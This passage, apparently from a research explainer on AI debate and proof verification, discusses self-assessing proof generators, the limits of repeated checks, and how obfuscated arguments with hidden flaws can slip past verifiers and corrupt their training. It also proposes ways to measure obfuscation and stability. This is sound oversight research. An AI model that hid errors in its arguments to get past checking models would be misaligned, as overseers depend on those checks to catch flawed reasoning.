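The generator also had to assess its own work. The proof counted for 76% of its reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment correctly explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the self-assessment rates it as perfect.

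Li and colleagues call this training debate-like. As in full-transcript debate, one model names an error and another checks only whether the error is real, which is easier than searching for it. But the models aren't playing a zero-sum game, and the training started from experts' scores, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. AI systems have since proved far harder theorems, but these results show that critics can be good enough to train a model on arguments where every step must be valid.

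The proofs were short enough for a model to read in full, so they are among the small arguments that Barnes and Christiano already trusted. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept revising a proof until it passed 64 separate checks or they ran out of attempts. If each check has an independent 5% chance of finding an error, 64 checks will find it 96% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will find it only 6% of the time, and if none of the checks can detect that kind of error, they will never find it.

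A missed error can also affect the verifier's later training. In the last two rounds, software replaced the human experts and labeled a proof correct if no check found a genuine problem. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But the rule wrongly labels an obfuscated argument correct, and the verifier then learns to accept such arguments.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, found that models' accuracy at detecting errors in real mathematical proofs dropped sharply as the proofs got longer. The models they tested are now well out of date. Current models can probably check longer proofs before their accuracy drops, but nobody has shown that the drop has gone away.

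One response is to shorten each check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a model rewrites a proof as self-contained modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks them one at a time. The number of checks still grows with the length of the proof.

Another response is to train verifiers on better examples. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on human labels. The wrong steps were Claude's own mistakes, so they may not resemble the errors a debater would choose to hide.

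### Measuring obfuscation

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to directly measure obfuscation or stability in debates between language models. Guan and Hou came closest in their choice of protocol, but they had no set of arguments with hidden flaws and recorded nothing that would reveal obfuscation. They recommend tests with deep trees and subclaims that are much harder to check than to write, once the debaters can learn the ordinary game.

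Some of the materials needed to measure obfuscation already exist. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can check whether a critic names a real flaw or merely persuades the judge. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares a model's verdict on a proof, and the errors it names, with those of experts. The gap between a model's accuracy on verdicts and its accuracy on errors would be a rough measure. This gap is large in the factoring trick, for example, where Bob is almost always right that Alice's argument contains an error but almost never locates it correctly.

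To test stability, researchers would instead have to collect real arguments, split them into subclaims and count how many subclaims would have to be wrong to overturn each conclusion. Without such counts, nobody can say how many of the questions people want to ask AI systems have arguments robust enough for the protocols that depend on stability.
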